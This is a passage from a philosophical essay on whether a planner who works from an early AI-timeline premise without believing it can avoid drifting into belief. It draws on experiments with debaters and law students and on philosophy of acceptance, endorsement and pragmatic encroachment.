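Students in a laboratory may be unusually easy to sway. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where participants have often spent years arguing for positions they don't hold. Before each round the organisers announce a motion, for example that the EU should not have introduced freedom of movement, and assign the sides at random. Debaters get 15 minutes to prepare and can't look anything up.

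The researchers questioned the debaters before the tournament, between preparation and the debate, and after the debate. They asked how likely it was that a factual statement was true, and they chose statements that would help one side. One was that more than 35% of British people interviewed in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also asked how likely it was that teams arguing the debater's side would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. A debater's confidence in her own skill shouldn't affect her answer to that question. Finally, debaters divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause the motion concerned.

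Under a scoring rule, a debater who reported a probability r that a statement was true won a prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if it was true and 1 − r² if it was false. A report of 0.6 gave her a 0.84 chance of winning if the statement was true and a 0.64 chance if it was false. By her own estimate, her chance of winning was highest when she reported the probability she believed.

In the survey before the tournament, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on which side would win in other debates, with each group leaning towards its own side. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If both groups moved equally far, the average debater ended up about 3.5 points from a neutral person's view of the facts. The groups' charitable giving hardly differed at first, but after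 the debate there was a small, statistically significant gap of about a fifth of a step on a scale of nine.

Debaters then spent an hour listening to good arguments for the other side, and remembered them. At the online tournaments, the number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only from 7.2 to 5.1 points, and the gap in confidence widened from 5.9 to 7.9. Neither change in the gaps was statistically significant, though the study was probably large enough to detect a halving of the factual gap. When the researchers asked the factual questions again on the second day, that gap was still 80% as large as it had been after the debate.

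Raising the prize tenfold, from €5 to €50, made no detectable difference to factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The test was also mild, because small errors barely lower the chance of winning under the scoring rule. A debater who thinks 50% but has talked herself into 53.5% lowers her chance of the prize by about 0.0012, an expected loss of 6 cents when the prize is €50. The result shows that larger prizes don't remove small distortions that cost almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about someone who could waste years of work.

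Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as biased about which side would win. Being aware of the bias probably doesn't prevent it. The tournaments' adjudicators, who know the debating world well, predicted that the two sides' views would diverge, and they guessed the gap in confidence almost exactly.

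### How large the effect is

Across all three of their measures, Schwardmann and colleagues found an effect about a fifth as large as the average in the laboratory studies they reviewed. They suggest the gap arose because journals have favoured striking results and laboratory researchers have picked especially divisive topics. In a well-known laboratory study from 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of participants negotiate the settlement of a fictitious lawsuit and measured how far apart the partners' views of it were. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and also found smaller effects, about half the original size.

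The size of the shift also varied widely by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, debaters' factual beliefs shifted more than three times as far as the average, and on a few motions they didn't shift towards the assigned side at all. The average could therefore be far off for a single subject, such as the date of some advance in AI.

These experiments are consistent with Cohen's distinction. In their private estimates, none of these advocates were close to certain of their assigned side, though they had to argue as if they were. Defence interns in the first experiment gave an average probability of 50% that Hans was the thief, and prosecution interns gave 66%. The stronger prediction, that being assigned a side won't change a competent advocate's opinion, fails on average. Law students and champion debaters moved towards their own sides without new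 evidence that the other group lacked, so their movement counts as drift in credence. Nobody tested whether the advocates had come to believe their side outright, and the weak result for charitable giving is a slight reason to doubt that many did.

### What narrows the gap

Telling advocates to be neutral doesn't seem to be enough. In two semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students that they were now stepping out of their role and that he wanted a neutral observer's opinion. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. He found no evidence that the reminder helped, but his sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

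Asking people to argue against themselves works better. In a later study by Babcock and colleagues, the bias disappeared when participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) randomly assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to either side of a personal injury claim. Students who listed the weaknesses of their side predicted the court's award with less bias. This included students who strongly disliked ambiguity, who were otherwise the most biased. But the exercise didn't change their views of what settlement would be fair. And it failed when other researchers tried it with practising lawyers on their own cases. The researchers suspected that lawyers have too much invested in a real case for a short exercise to change their judgment.

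Another method is to break the question into parts. Spamann describes a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer that removed the bias by having participants give a separate probability for each input to a calculation and then showing them the result. People can slant an overall impression more easily than six numbers that they have to be able to defend individually.

The most useful finding for a planner is that people are more biased when they learn their side before reading the case. In Babcock's 1995 experiment, some pairs learned their sides before they read the case and others only afterwards. Partners who learned afterwards were about $25,000 closer together in their predictions of the judge's award. Most of the bias seems to enter while people are reading, when an advocate who already has a side judges each document by whether it helps or hurts that side.

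### The planner compared with the advocate

The planner has one clear advantage over lawyers and debaters because she can work out her credence before she adopts her premise. Lawyers usually hear about a case from the client who is hiring them, and the debaters knew their side before they thought of any arguments. If the planner settles on 15% and writes down her evidence before she has a strategy to protect, she is in the position of the pairs who read the file first. She loses this advantage if she learns about AI timelines after joining an organisation that already plans on the early date.

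The planner's task is different too. An advocate has to produce reasons why her side is right. Before their debates, the debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. A planner who accepts the early date asks what to do if it is real. Her answers are lists of hires and experiments, which give her no reason to think the date more likely. That should make drift less likely for her than for an advocate, but people had to defend their premise in all of the experiments described here, so nobody has tested this. The protection also disappears whenever she has to defend the date to a funder, a board or a sceptical recruit. She is then an advocate herself, and 15 minutes was enough to shift the debaters' beliefs.

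An advocate may also benefit from believing her own case. There is weak evidence that debaters got slightly higher marks when their opinions before the tournament matched their assigned side. In moot court, however, Eigen and Listokin found that the most confident students received worse marks from their writing instructors. Either way, the planner wouldn't do better work on early-date projects by overestimating the chance that the date is early.

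The planner presumably also wants to know if her premise is false, while an advocate wants to win, but this difference matters less than one would expect. Engel and Glöckner's interns wanted the prize and had nothing left to win for their side, but they were still biased. Wanting to be accurate probably helps only if it leads the planner to do something specific, such as writing out the case for a later date or giving separate probabilities to the steps that an early date requires.

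Other differences make drift more likely for the planner. The debaters knew that chance had picked their side, so the assignment gave them no evidence about the merits. The planner chose her premise for its leverage, which is no evidence about the date either, but this is easy to forget after a year. A new colleague who never heard the reason would see able people organising their work around an early date and reasonably conclude that they think it probable.

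The planner also has no opponent. The debates did little to shrink the gap between the assigned sides, but they did bring participants with different politics closer together. Before a debate, left-leaning and right-leaning participants were 4.6 points apart on the facts, each group favouring its own politics. Afterwards they were 1.4 points apart. Schwardmann and colleagues think the two gaps behaved differently because everybody was defending an assigned side during the debate, but nobody was defending their politics, since many had to argue against their own leanings. If so, hearing the other view changes people's opinions mainly on questions where they have no position to defend. The planner would then learn more from talking about dates with someone who expects AI to take longer if she wasn't also trying to justify her strategy to them.

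Finally, an advocate's role ends when the trial finishes or the debater is assigned a side on a new motion. Engel and Glöckner cite earlier work in which distorted weightings of evidence faded after a while, and suggest that lawyers might benefit from a cooling-off period. The planner gets no such period while her strategy is in force. The moot court studies suggest that a role's effect doesn't grow with time spent in it, but the longest exposure in those studies was a few weeks.

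On balance, the way the planner adopts her premise makes her safer than the advocate at first, but her disadvantages build up and leave her more exposed a year later.

A shift like the advocates' would lower the threshold in the planner's test, which compares G/H with (1 − c)/c, the odds against the early date. If drift multiplies the odds in favour of the date by some factor, it divides the threshold by the same factor. In the first mock trial, the two sides' estimates of guilt lay 8 points either side of the midpoint, a shift that multiplies the odds by about 1.4. For the debaters the factor is about 1.15. These factors would raise the planner's 15% to about 20% and 17%, respectively, and lower her threshold from 5.67 to about 4 and 4.9. A jump from 15% to 40% would multiply the odds by almost 4, far more than the average shift in any of these probability estimates. A project with a G/H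 of 4.5 would still fail her test with the debaters' drift, but it would wrongly pass with the mock-trial interns'.

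## The scientist who uses a theory without believing it

The builder used his premise for one budget and the defence lawyer uses his for one trial, but the planner can use hers for almost everything. Suppose she leaves a secure university job to work on the early-date scenario, stops paying into her pension so that she can afford an extra assistant, moves to the city where her colleagues live and puts off having a child. Most of her reading and conversations are about the same scenario. She still says 15% when somebody asks her how likely the early date is. But she hardly ever acts on that figure now, so it is fair to ask how accepting the early date still differs from believing it.

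Many scientists spend their whole careers working with one theory, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether those scientists have to believe it.

### Van Fraassen's scientist

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argues that scientists need to believe only part of a theory they use. On this view, which he calls constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains this as meaning, roughly, that their claims about observable things and events are true. A scientist who accepts a theory believes it is empirically adequate, but can stay neutral on its claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons.

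Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, illustrates the difference with light. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box and used a lamp and lenses to send light into it so that the light hits neither the walls nor anything inside. Someone who looks in sees only black. When she moves a lever, an object enters the light's path and shines brightly. She sees the object light up but never sees the light itself. So she could believe everything a theory of light says about which objects will be visible, while having no opinion on whether light is a thing that travels through the box.

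A scientist who accepts a theory also commits to dealing with new observations in its terms, and she bets that she will never have to give it up to account for them. If she accepts it strongly, she answers questions about it as an authority and talks as if electrons simply exist. Van Fraassen describes her as "conceptually immersed" in the theory. The planner is immersed in much the same way. When recruits ask how long the team has, she says two years, without adding a probability each time.

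But the planner's premise is entirely about observable events. If AI systems take over all the work of AI research within two years, people will be able to see that they have. So believing that the early date fits everything observable is the same as believing the early date. Paglieri makes a similar point about ordinary factual statements, which he thinks people can rarely accept in van Fraassen's sense without believing them. The planner also expects observation to show that the early date was wrong, whereas van Fraassen's scientist expects her theory to fit everything she could observe.

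*Reconstructed Empiricism* (Dellsén) describes a scientist who is closer to the planner. Alyssa is a deeply religious evolutionary biologist who uses the theory of natural selection in all her explanations and predictions at work. Her religion keeps her from believing any part of the theory, including what it implies about things she can observe. She still accepts it on Cohen's definition of acceptance, which Dellsén borrows. This is awkward for van Fraassen, who thought acceptance had to include some belief in the theory, but the planner needs this kind of acceptance without belief.

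Scientists also knowingly use theories that don't fit all the observations. The Stanford entry credits this point to Richard Healey and suggests in reply that scientists accept such theories only in a qualified way.

It is unclear whether real scientists hold back from belief. According to the same entry, a 2020 survey of practising scientists by Beebe and Dellsén found attitudes largely in line with van Fraassen's account. By contrast, Jones (2003) argues in *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* that there is strong empirical evidence that scientists' commitment to their theories is belief. Even if Jones is right, this wouldn't show that using a theory makes people believe it. A biologist who works with natural selection for twenty years also sees evidence for it throughout that time, and the evidence could explain the belief.

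### Horwich's objection

Horwich (1991), in *On the Nature and Norms of Theoretical Commitment*, argues that van Fraassen's scientist is impossible, because a scientist who is ready to rely on a theory whenever she predicts a result or plans an experiment already believes it. If she says she doesn't believe it, she is wrong about herself. Dellsén lists several philosophers who have made versions of this objection, and one, Paul Teller, who reverses it and says that what van Fraassen calls belief is only acceptance.

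Horwich was writing about scientific theories, but his argument seems even stronger against a planner who uses her premise everywhere. For the builder, we can point to the bet he would make on the real total. Dellsén answers the objection similarly by comparing Alyssa with Bertie, who also uses natural selection at work but believes it is right about everything observable. They behave alike in the laboratory, but in everyday conversation Bertie will say that the theory makes correct predictions, and Alyssa won't. This answer works because Alyssa doesn't use the theory outside the laboratory, whereas the planner has few situations left in which she doesn't use her premise.

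*Acceptance without Belief* (1990) offers another reply. Van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, or credence, and the paper argues that accepting a theory doesn't require a high credence in it. This fits the planner's 15% well. But the reply addresses only half of her worry, because a person might believe something outright while giving it a low probability, as Jackson's jealous Jim does. There is also a practical difficulty. If the planner used her premise when pricing the $1 ticket on the early date, she would pay the full $1, and nobody could infer her 15% credence from her behavior.

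So she should keep at least one activity free of the premise, most obviously forecasting. Horwich counts making predictions among the things a believer is disposed to do. A planner who hires and saves for the early date, but predicts a later one whenever she is asked for a forecast, lacks one of those dispositions. Horwich could answer that she is just inconsistent, and that one contrary disposition doesn't outweigh many others.

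Dellsén's other answer is better for the planner. He points out that people can adopt a policy by deciding to, as they do when they become vegetarian or start exercising three times a week, but they can't easily decide to believe something. A planner could test whether she believes in the early date or only accepts it by asking what would make her stop relying on it. Suppose work X would do 10 units of good at the early date, and work Y would do 1 unit at a later date. Then she learns that Y would really do 2. She has learned nothing about the date, but the ratio has dropped from 10 to 5, below the 5.67 that her 15% credence in the early date requires. If she only accepts the early date, she should now stop using it as a premise. If she believes it, the news will hardly interest her, because she no longer expects the later date.

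This test works no matter how many parts of her life depend on the premise, and she can do it in her head. But people often mispredict their own reactions, and someone who has already changed jobs and cities has other reasons not to stop.

### Soter's answer

Soter doesn't discuss Horwich by name when she sets out her view, but her account contains a reply to him. Even if perfect acceptance looked just like belief from the outside, the two would come about differently. The believer reasons from the proposition without trying, while the accepter has to set up each part of that reasoning deliberately, in a long series of mental acts that starts with the decision to accept.

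Soter bases her account of acceptance on research into how people control their emotions. Some methods work before an emotion arises, such as avoiding the situation or finding a different way to look at it. Others leave the emotion in place and control its effects. Someone disgusted by a friend's cooking can keep a straight face, or even thank him warmly, while still feeling disgusted. Soter thinks people control a belief in this second way when they accept something that conflicts with it. A planner who accepts the early date still expects a later one, but she works to stop that expectation from guiding her.

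As in the cooking example, she can either set her belief aside or reason from a contrary one. In Soter's example, you believe that Joe stole some money. You might reason as if you had no idea who did it, or as if Amy did it. By taking a later date for granted, the planner is doing the equivalent of blaming Amy. She would depart less from her own opinion if she left the date open, but then her plans would have no fixed date in them.

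Horwich could say that Soter has described two ways of ending up with the same belief, one easy and one hard. But the extra effort of the hard way should eventually affect behaviour. In the research Soter cites, people who are holding back an emotion do worse at other demanding tasks. Suppose an experimenter asks the planner and a true believer, while both are doing difficult mental arithmetic, whether a bright student should start a five-year doctorate. The planner should sometimes say yes before she catches herself, and the believer should keep saying no.

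That prediction rests on an analogy, because Soter's evidence is about emotions. She also suggests that people may get better at accepting with practice, until the blocking becomes a habit. A planner who had reached that point might do as well on the arithmetic test as a believer, which would make Horwich's objection much harder to answer.

### Effort, tiredness and the temptation to believe

Soter expects that accepting a claim without believing it takes more effort the longer one does it, the more settings one does it in, and the further the claim is from one's evidence. She can suppose that a herd of angry elephants is waiting outside her apartment and work out what would follow, but she couldn't live as if it were true. A scenario with a credence of 15% is far easier to live by than the elephants, and one with a credence of 40% would be easier still.

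The planner relies on a premise she doubts in nearly every setting, for years, which is about the most demanding way to use a premise without believing it. Soter cites studies in which people who routinely suppress their feelings think less well in general and feel worse, and other researchers have linked the habit to depression, anxiety and symptoms of stress. Some of these findings are only associations, so unhappy people may just have more to suppress. If something similar holds for premises, though, relying on one she doubts takes some of the planner's attention, in addition to leading her to turn down projects.

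When she is tired, she acts on her old belief again. She tells a student to take the long degree after all, or signs a ten-year lease. These lapses spoil the plan, but they are reassuring because they mean that she still expects the later date. She should worry more if they stop, because she will have either become skilled at keeping that belief out of her decisions or lost it.

Psychologists generally find that people do better when they reinterpret a situation than when they suppress their feelings about it. So Soter thinks a person who means to accept something for a long time may be tempted to make herself believe it, since that might be easier. She could look for new evidence, reread the old evidence or think up explanations. Soter doesn't recommend this, because it takes time, may not work and is a suspect way to form beliefs. But the planner can also come to believe without trying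 to. Each article that makes the early date look likelier also makes the next day's work a little easier, which gives her a motive to read another one.

### From 15% to 67% without a false report

The planner's beliefs could also drift without any such motive. Soter notes that someone who accepts a proposition for a long time pays attention to different things and gathers different evidence than someone who never accepted it. This may change her beliefs without her intending it.

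Suppose that over six months the planner comes across six signs that the early date is right, such as reports of AI systems doing research tasks faster than anyone had expected. She judges each sign to be 1.5 times as likely to appear if the early date is right as if it is wrong, a figure called the sign's likelihood ratio. Her starting credence of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. Multiplying by 1.5 six times raises the odds by a factor of about 11.4, to about 2.01, which is a credence of 67%.

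The arithmetic is right, but even if all six reports are accurate, the likelihood ratio of 1.5 is wrong. It would be correct for a report she picked at random. Suppose that 30% of the reports she might read would contain such a sign if the early date is right, and 20% if it is wrong. That gives 1.5. But each month she looked through thirteen reports, because following this scenario is her job, and remembered the one that stood out. The chance that at least one of thirteen reports contains a sign is about 99% if the early date is right and 94.5% if it is wrong. So each find has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, and six of them raise her probability for the early date from 15% to only 19%.

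Her small amount of new evidence justifies four points of the increase, but the other 48 are drift. That drift makes her test too easy for work X to pass. At 19%, X must do about 4.2 times as much good in its scenario as Y does in its own, but at 67% it passes even if it does only half as much.

She could miscount the six signs in other ways, or count them better:

| How she treats the six signs | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence |
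|---|---|---|
| Six separate signs, each met by chance | 11.4 | 67% |
| Six reports of the same underlying result | 1.5 | 21% |
| Six searches that would nearly always have found something | 1.34 | 19% |
| Six signs, plus three reports without a sign for each | 1.03 | 15% |

Reports that contain no sign are also evidence. In the example, 70% of reports would have none if the early date is right and 80% if it is wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.875, so three reports without a sign almost exactly cancel one with a sign. So 19% is right only if all she remembers is that she found at least one sign each month. If she had kept count and found that just one report in thirteen contained a sign, month after month, her credence should have dropped well below 1%. Nobody has likelihood ratios this exact for AI timelines, and real reports aren't independent, so the figures show only how large the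 error can get.

Unlike the shifts in the experiments on advocates, this drift can happen without an opponent or an assigned side. It won't feel like bias to the planner, because she can produce all six reports. She needs to keep reading about the early scenario to do her work well, but she can separate that reading from the evidence she uses for her forecast. She might choose a list of sources in advance and count all of them, whatever they say, or ask a colleague who works on a longer horizon to keep the count.

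### Ellie's moths

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes a kind of commitment that doesn't require belief. The philosopher's example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think its brilliant colours warn predators that it is toxic, and Ellie thinks they are probably right. But hardly anyone is working on a newer idea, that the colours are signals between moths, so she takes it up. She gathers evidence for it, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Away from work, she will admit she doesn't believe it.

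Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. She uses the theory as a premise, plans her research around it, feels obliged to defend it and sticks with it despite a good deal of contrary evidence, but only within her field. Endorsement requires that she not know the theory is false, though she may think it unlikely, and that she be trying to advance inquiry. Fleisher thinks a field does better when some people are committed to unpopular views. He cites the dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores, which some scientists assign to a new human species and others to modern humans with a disease. According to the study he draws on, the disagreement led both camps to look for new evidence and reassess the old.

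On Fleisher's account, the planner's reason for using the early date is not a reason to endorse it. The date is a live possibility at 15%, so she meets that condition. If most forecasters were studying later dates, she could also develop the best case for an early one for the good of forecasting, much as Ellie does for her signals. But her actual reason is leverage, and Fleisher excludes reasons that don't belong to the standards of the field. He rules out picking a theory because the lab is near a good sandwich shop, even if better lunches would make for better thinking. Preventing a disaster is a far more serious reason, but it also has no bearing on which forecasts deserve study.

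Endorsement is also appropriate only within the field. Fleisher thinks that laypeople, and probably policy-makers, should defer to experts, so Ellie's kind of commitment is no basis for advising a ministry. It wouldn't justify the planner's decisions about her pension either. She would have to justify those decisions with the leverage test.

Even inside the field, endorsement carries a risk that Ellie's story leaves out. She has to defend her theory, and the law students and debaters who defended a side shifted towards believing it. She can safely stay committed despite contrary evidence only if her credence still responds to that evidence. Ellie also asserts things she doesn't believe, which raises a question of honesty. *A Defense of Endorsement* argues that this can be perfectly sincere because it isn't deceptive. That is plausible among entomologists who know how their colleagues talk,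 but a recruit who hears the planner say "two years" while deciding whether to leave university probably doesn't know that planners talk this way.

### Salamon's bakery

Anna Salamon's *Believing In* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, allows the planner more, because it treats believing in something as a useful attitude separate from ordinary belief. At a test session for CFAR, a group that teaches reasoning skills, Salamon asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She thought then that they had misunderstood, but she now thinks they were describing this other attitude. She compares it to backing a crowdfunding campaign, which may succeed because people back it, whereas an ordinary belief is like a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect. A baker who believes in her bakery is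 putting resources into it and predicting that putting in more would be worthwhile, and she needn't be too surprised if it fails.

Salamon's most useful example is writing a difficult email. She might "believe in" finishing it in three hours, because a fixed target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. She might still predict that it will take longer, since many things could slow her down and almost nothing could speed her up. She needed about 20 hours of practice at hard games to learn to keep the two apart, by trying her hardest to win while expecting to lose.

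The planner could publicly commit her whole working life to something on these terms for the good it might do. Leverage is an acceptable reason here. But the early date is the wrong thing to believe in, because her commitment has almost no effect on when AI systems take over AI research, whereas Salamon's effort does affect when the email gets finished. She can believe in her own project instead, for example that her team will have a set of safeguards ready within two years. This would give her staff the fixed point they need, and they would be less likely to mistake a deadline for a forecast.

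Salamon also distinguishes this attitude from deception by asking whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker arrived at it. Suppose the planner asks a funder for money and shows him the 15%, the estimates of G and H, and the calculation. If he still wants to pay, her talk of two years was fair. If he wanted to pay only because he thought the early date was probable, she has misled him, even if she never stated a probability.

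One person who reviewed the post for the forum doubted that the attitude is new. He thought it came down to an ordinary belief that good things will happen if one invests in something, plus a public declaration, and he suspected that telling yourself you will finish in three hours is half-knowing self-deception. Another reviewer liked the idea and gave the example of a friend who carries off large projects because he has "delusion on his side". If believing in something looks like that from the outside, it is hard to tell from drift. Salamon's evidence is her own experience and that of a few people who describe something similar, and she says she is particularly curious how well it works with teams.

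## The traveller who must catch the right train

So far, the good the planner could do has been her reason for using the early date as a premise, and only evidence could give her a reason to believe it. But some philosophers defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that what a person stands to lose can affect whether she knows something or may justifiably believe it. If this view is right, the planner might hope that her own stakes entitle her to believe in the early date.

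*Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (Fantl and McGrath 2002) describes two travellers at Back Bay Station in Boston. One is going to see friends in Providence and barely cares whether the train makes the small stops on the way. She asks the man next to her, who says the ticket seller told him it does. She believes him, which seems fine. The other traveller's career depends on getting to Foxboro, one of the small stops. She overhears the same exchange about a train that leaves in 15 minutes. It occurs to her that the man has no reason to care about Foxboro and may have misunderstood the ticket seller, so she decides to check for herself, which also seems right.

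Both travellers have the same evidence, a stranger's casual remark. Yet Fantl and McGrath think that the first one knows the train stops in Foxboro and the second one doesn't. If so, evidence alone can't settle whether a belief is justified. (By "justified" they mean that the evidence is good enough for knowledge.)

The difference in stakes explains why the travellers should act differently, as it did for Sam at the ditch and the chasm, but not why they should differ in what they know. Fantl and McGrath mention two philosophers who would resist the claim that they differ in knowledge. Richard Foley would say that it is equally rational for both travellers to believe the man, but irresponsible for the second not to check further. Keith Lehrer suggests that a person in her position may know and still be wrong to say "I know" when the stakes are so high.

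### Do people's judgments follow the stakes?

Philosophers who tell such stories usually expect any competent speaker to give the same verdicts. Rose, Machery and colleagues tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. In their story, Bob wants to deposit some money on Saturday to avoid Friday's queue at the bank. His wife says that the bank may be closed. Bob says he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. The bank will in fact be open. In one version the deposit isn't urgent, and in the other the couple will be in serious trouble if the money isn't in their account by Monday.

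The researchers kept only the 78% of participants who could say how much was at stake. Of these, 85% of the low-stakes group and 82% of the high-stakes group said that Bob's claim to know was true. Some of them might have been answering from Bob's point of view, so the researchers also asked whether Bob knows or only thinks he knows. The figures fell to 63% and 58%. Both gaps between the groups are tiny, though statistically significant with so many participants. Changing the stakes moved the answers by at most 5 points, compared with more than 20 for changing the wording of the question.

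The gap was significant in Spain, the UK and Japan on the original question, and in Germany and the United States on the stricter one. No country had a significant gap on both questions. Rose and colleagues wonder whether the slight effect among Americans explains why some influential American philosophers expected a stakes effect.

Other experimenters have found larger effects by asking how much evidence a person needs. In a study by Ángel Pinillos, participants said how many times a student, Peter, must proofread his paper before he knows that it has no typos. The median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a lot. Rose and colleagues reply that the same gap appears when "knows" becomes "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". If so, people are responding to what Peter *has to* do, rather than to anything specific to knowledge.

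*A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, a later study whose authors include Rose's colleagues Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich, used both methods with 17 populations in 11 countries. When the story fixed the evidence, stakes made no detectable difference. When participants said how much evidence the person would need, stakes did matter, and this held across cultures. The study attributes this to a difference between people's beliefs about when to credit someone with knowledge and what they do when judging a particular case. *The stakes effect*, which reports a newer experiment, describes the evidence to date as inconclusive at best.

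Even a clear result wouldn't have helped the planner. In Bob's and Peter's stories, high stakes mean a heavy loss for being wrong, and the participants who responded to the stakes wanted more evidence. The planner mostly stands to gain a lot if she is right. An experiment about her would have to vary that gain and test whether people are satisfied with less evidence when it is larger.

### The principle and its converse

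Fantl and McGrath argue from what knowledge allows a person to do, because they consider reactions to stories too weak to be decisive. Suppose you know that the train stops in Foxboro, and that if it does, boarding now is the best thing you can do. Then you seem to know that boarding now is best, and it is rational to board. It would be very odd to say that you know the train stops there, and know that you should board if it does, but had better not board. So if boarding isn't rational, you don't know that the train stops there.

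They extend this from knowledge to justified belief. Take someone who knows a proposition, and someone else who has the same evidence and wants the same things but falls short of knowledge for some other reason. What it is rational to do depends on evidence and wants, so it is the same for both. That leads to their principle:

*A person is justified in believing p only if it is rational for her to act as if p.*

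It is rational to act as if p when the acts that are rational supposing that p is true are the same as those that are rational given how uncertain p is. The first traveller meets this condition because she should board without checking, whether or not we suppose that the train stops in Foxboro. The second does not, because she should board at once if we suppose that it stops there, but given her uncertainty she should check first.

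The principle is controversial. In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath himself examines the reply that a known proposition always has enough support to serve as a reason for action, but that what a person knows doesn't vary with the stakes. In one version of this reply, the second traveller could know that the train stops in Foxboro, but something about her situation would prevent that fact from being a good reason to board.

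The planner can leave that dispute aside, because even if the principle is true, it doesn't justify her in believing the early date. She would like to argue as follows. If work X does ten times as much good at the early date as work Y does at a later one, she should choose X at her 15% credence in the early date. She should also choose X if she assumes the early date. So it is rational for her to act as if the early date is real, and she is justified in believing it.

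The last step needs the converse of the principle, that whenever it is rational to act as if p, one is justified in believing p. Fantl and McGrath don't claim this, and it doesn't follow from their claim that one is justified in believing p only if it is rational to act as if p.

It can also be rational to act as if something is true without being justified in believing it. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that your house will catch fire, and a $20 smoke alarm would save you $50,000 if it did. The alarm is worth $250 on average, so you should buy it. You should also buy it if you assume there will be a fire. If this were the only decision you faced, it would be rational to act as if your house will catch fire, but you would have no justification for believing that it will.

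The planner's argument also goes wrong a step earlier. To act as if p, she must do so in all her decisions, and she has looked only at the choice between X and Y. If she supposes that the early date is real, she should stop paying into her pension, but if she gives it a 15% probability, she should keep paying. So it isn't rational for her to act as if the early date is real, and by Fantl and McGrath's principle she isn't justified in believing it. One decision like this is enough to show that, even if in many others she should make the same choice on either assumption.

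Fantl and McGrath approvingly quote the philosopher Christopher Hookway, who suggests that the more we risk by doing nothing, the readier we are to act on limited evidence. This is close to the planner's thinking, but it concerns only readiness to act, and nobody disputes that leverage can justify acting on a 15% chance.

### When assuming the premise changes nothing

Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, agrees that the two travellers differ, but thinks the difference lies in what it takes to count as believing something. In his version, Harry and Louise are running for a train that may be a local, which stops where they want to go, or an express, which doesn't. They hear a passenger say it's a local, and both become about 90% confident that it is. If it turns out to be an express, Louise gets home a few minutes late and Harry misses the start of his daughter's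 soccer game. Louise should get on and Harry should wait for the next train. Weatherson thinks the same 90% confidence amounts to a belief for Louise but not for Harry. The stakes don't change how confident either should be.

This rests on the idea that to believe something is to treat it as true when deciding what to do. Roughly, a person believes p if assuming p would not change any of her preferences. Louise would rather catch the train, and still would if she assumed that it was a local. Harry would rather wait, but he would rather catch the train if he made that assumption. The full condition is that, for any options A and B and any background assumption q that the person takes seriously, she prefers A to B given q exactly when she prefers A to B given both q and p.

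This is a definition of belief, so it gives a sufficient condition as well as a necessary one, whereas Fantl and McGrath offer only a necessary condition for justified belief. The sufficient condition causes a problem in the planner's case. Suppose every project she could choose is worthless unless the early date is real. If it is real, one project would do 10 units of good and another would do 3.

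| Credence in the early date | Expected value of the larger project | Expected value of the smaller project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The larger project is better on every row, and by the same ratio. Assuming the early date therefore changes none of her preferences, so on the rough definition she believes in that date at any credence above zero, even one in a thousand. The definition has the same problem with Bratman's soldier. Once he has only his battlefield tour left to plan, he would count as believing that he will survive, however much he doubts it.

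The planner isn't really in the soldier's position, since some of her possible work would be useful at the later date. But Weatherson counts only options that are open to a person and that she takes seriously when deciding. He needs this limit because of bets that nobody will ever offer him. For the prize of eternal paradise, he would bet a penny that a statue will wave back at him through some quantum fluke, but he would refuse the bet if he assumed that the statue won't wave. If that bet counted, it would follow that he doesn't believe that statues won't wave at him, which is absurd. But after a year in which nobody has brought the planner a project for the later date, she may no longer take such projects seriously. Under Weatherson's limit, her preferences could then pass the rough test just because she has stopped thinking about the options that would make her fail it.

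Weatherson adds another condition to handle propositions that don't matter to anyone's decisions. He believes that Julius Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. None of Weatherson's choices depend on this, so assuming that Caesar ate changes nothing, and neither does assuming that Caesar went hungry. On the rough definition, Weatherson would believe both. He therefore counts believing and not believing a proposition among a person's options, and stipulates that she prefers believing it only if her credence in it is above 1/2.

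This means the planner doesn't count as a believer. At 15% credence, she prefers not believing in the early date. If she assumes that the date is real, her credence on that assumption is 1, and she prefers believing in it. So the assumption changes one of her preferences. The same reasoning applies at every credence up to 1/2, whatever her leverage.

The protection ends once her credence passes 1/2. A planner who has let six selected reports raise her credence from 15% to 67%, and who no longer thinks about later-date work, would count as believing in the early date. On this account she can't come to believe in it while her credence stays at 15%, so she could also watch for belief by checking her credence regularly.

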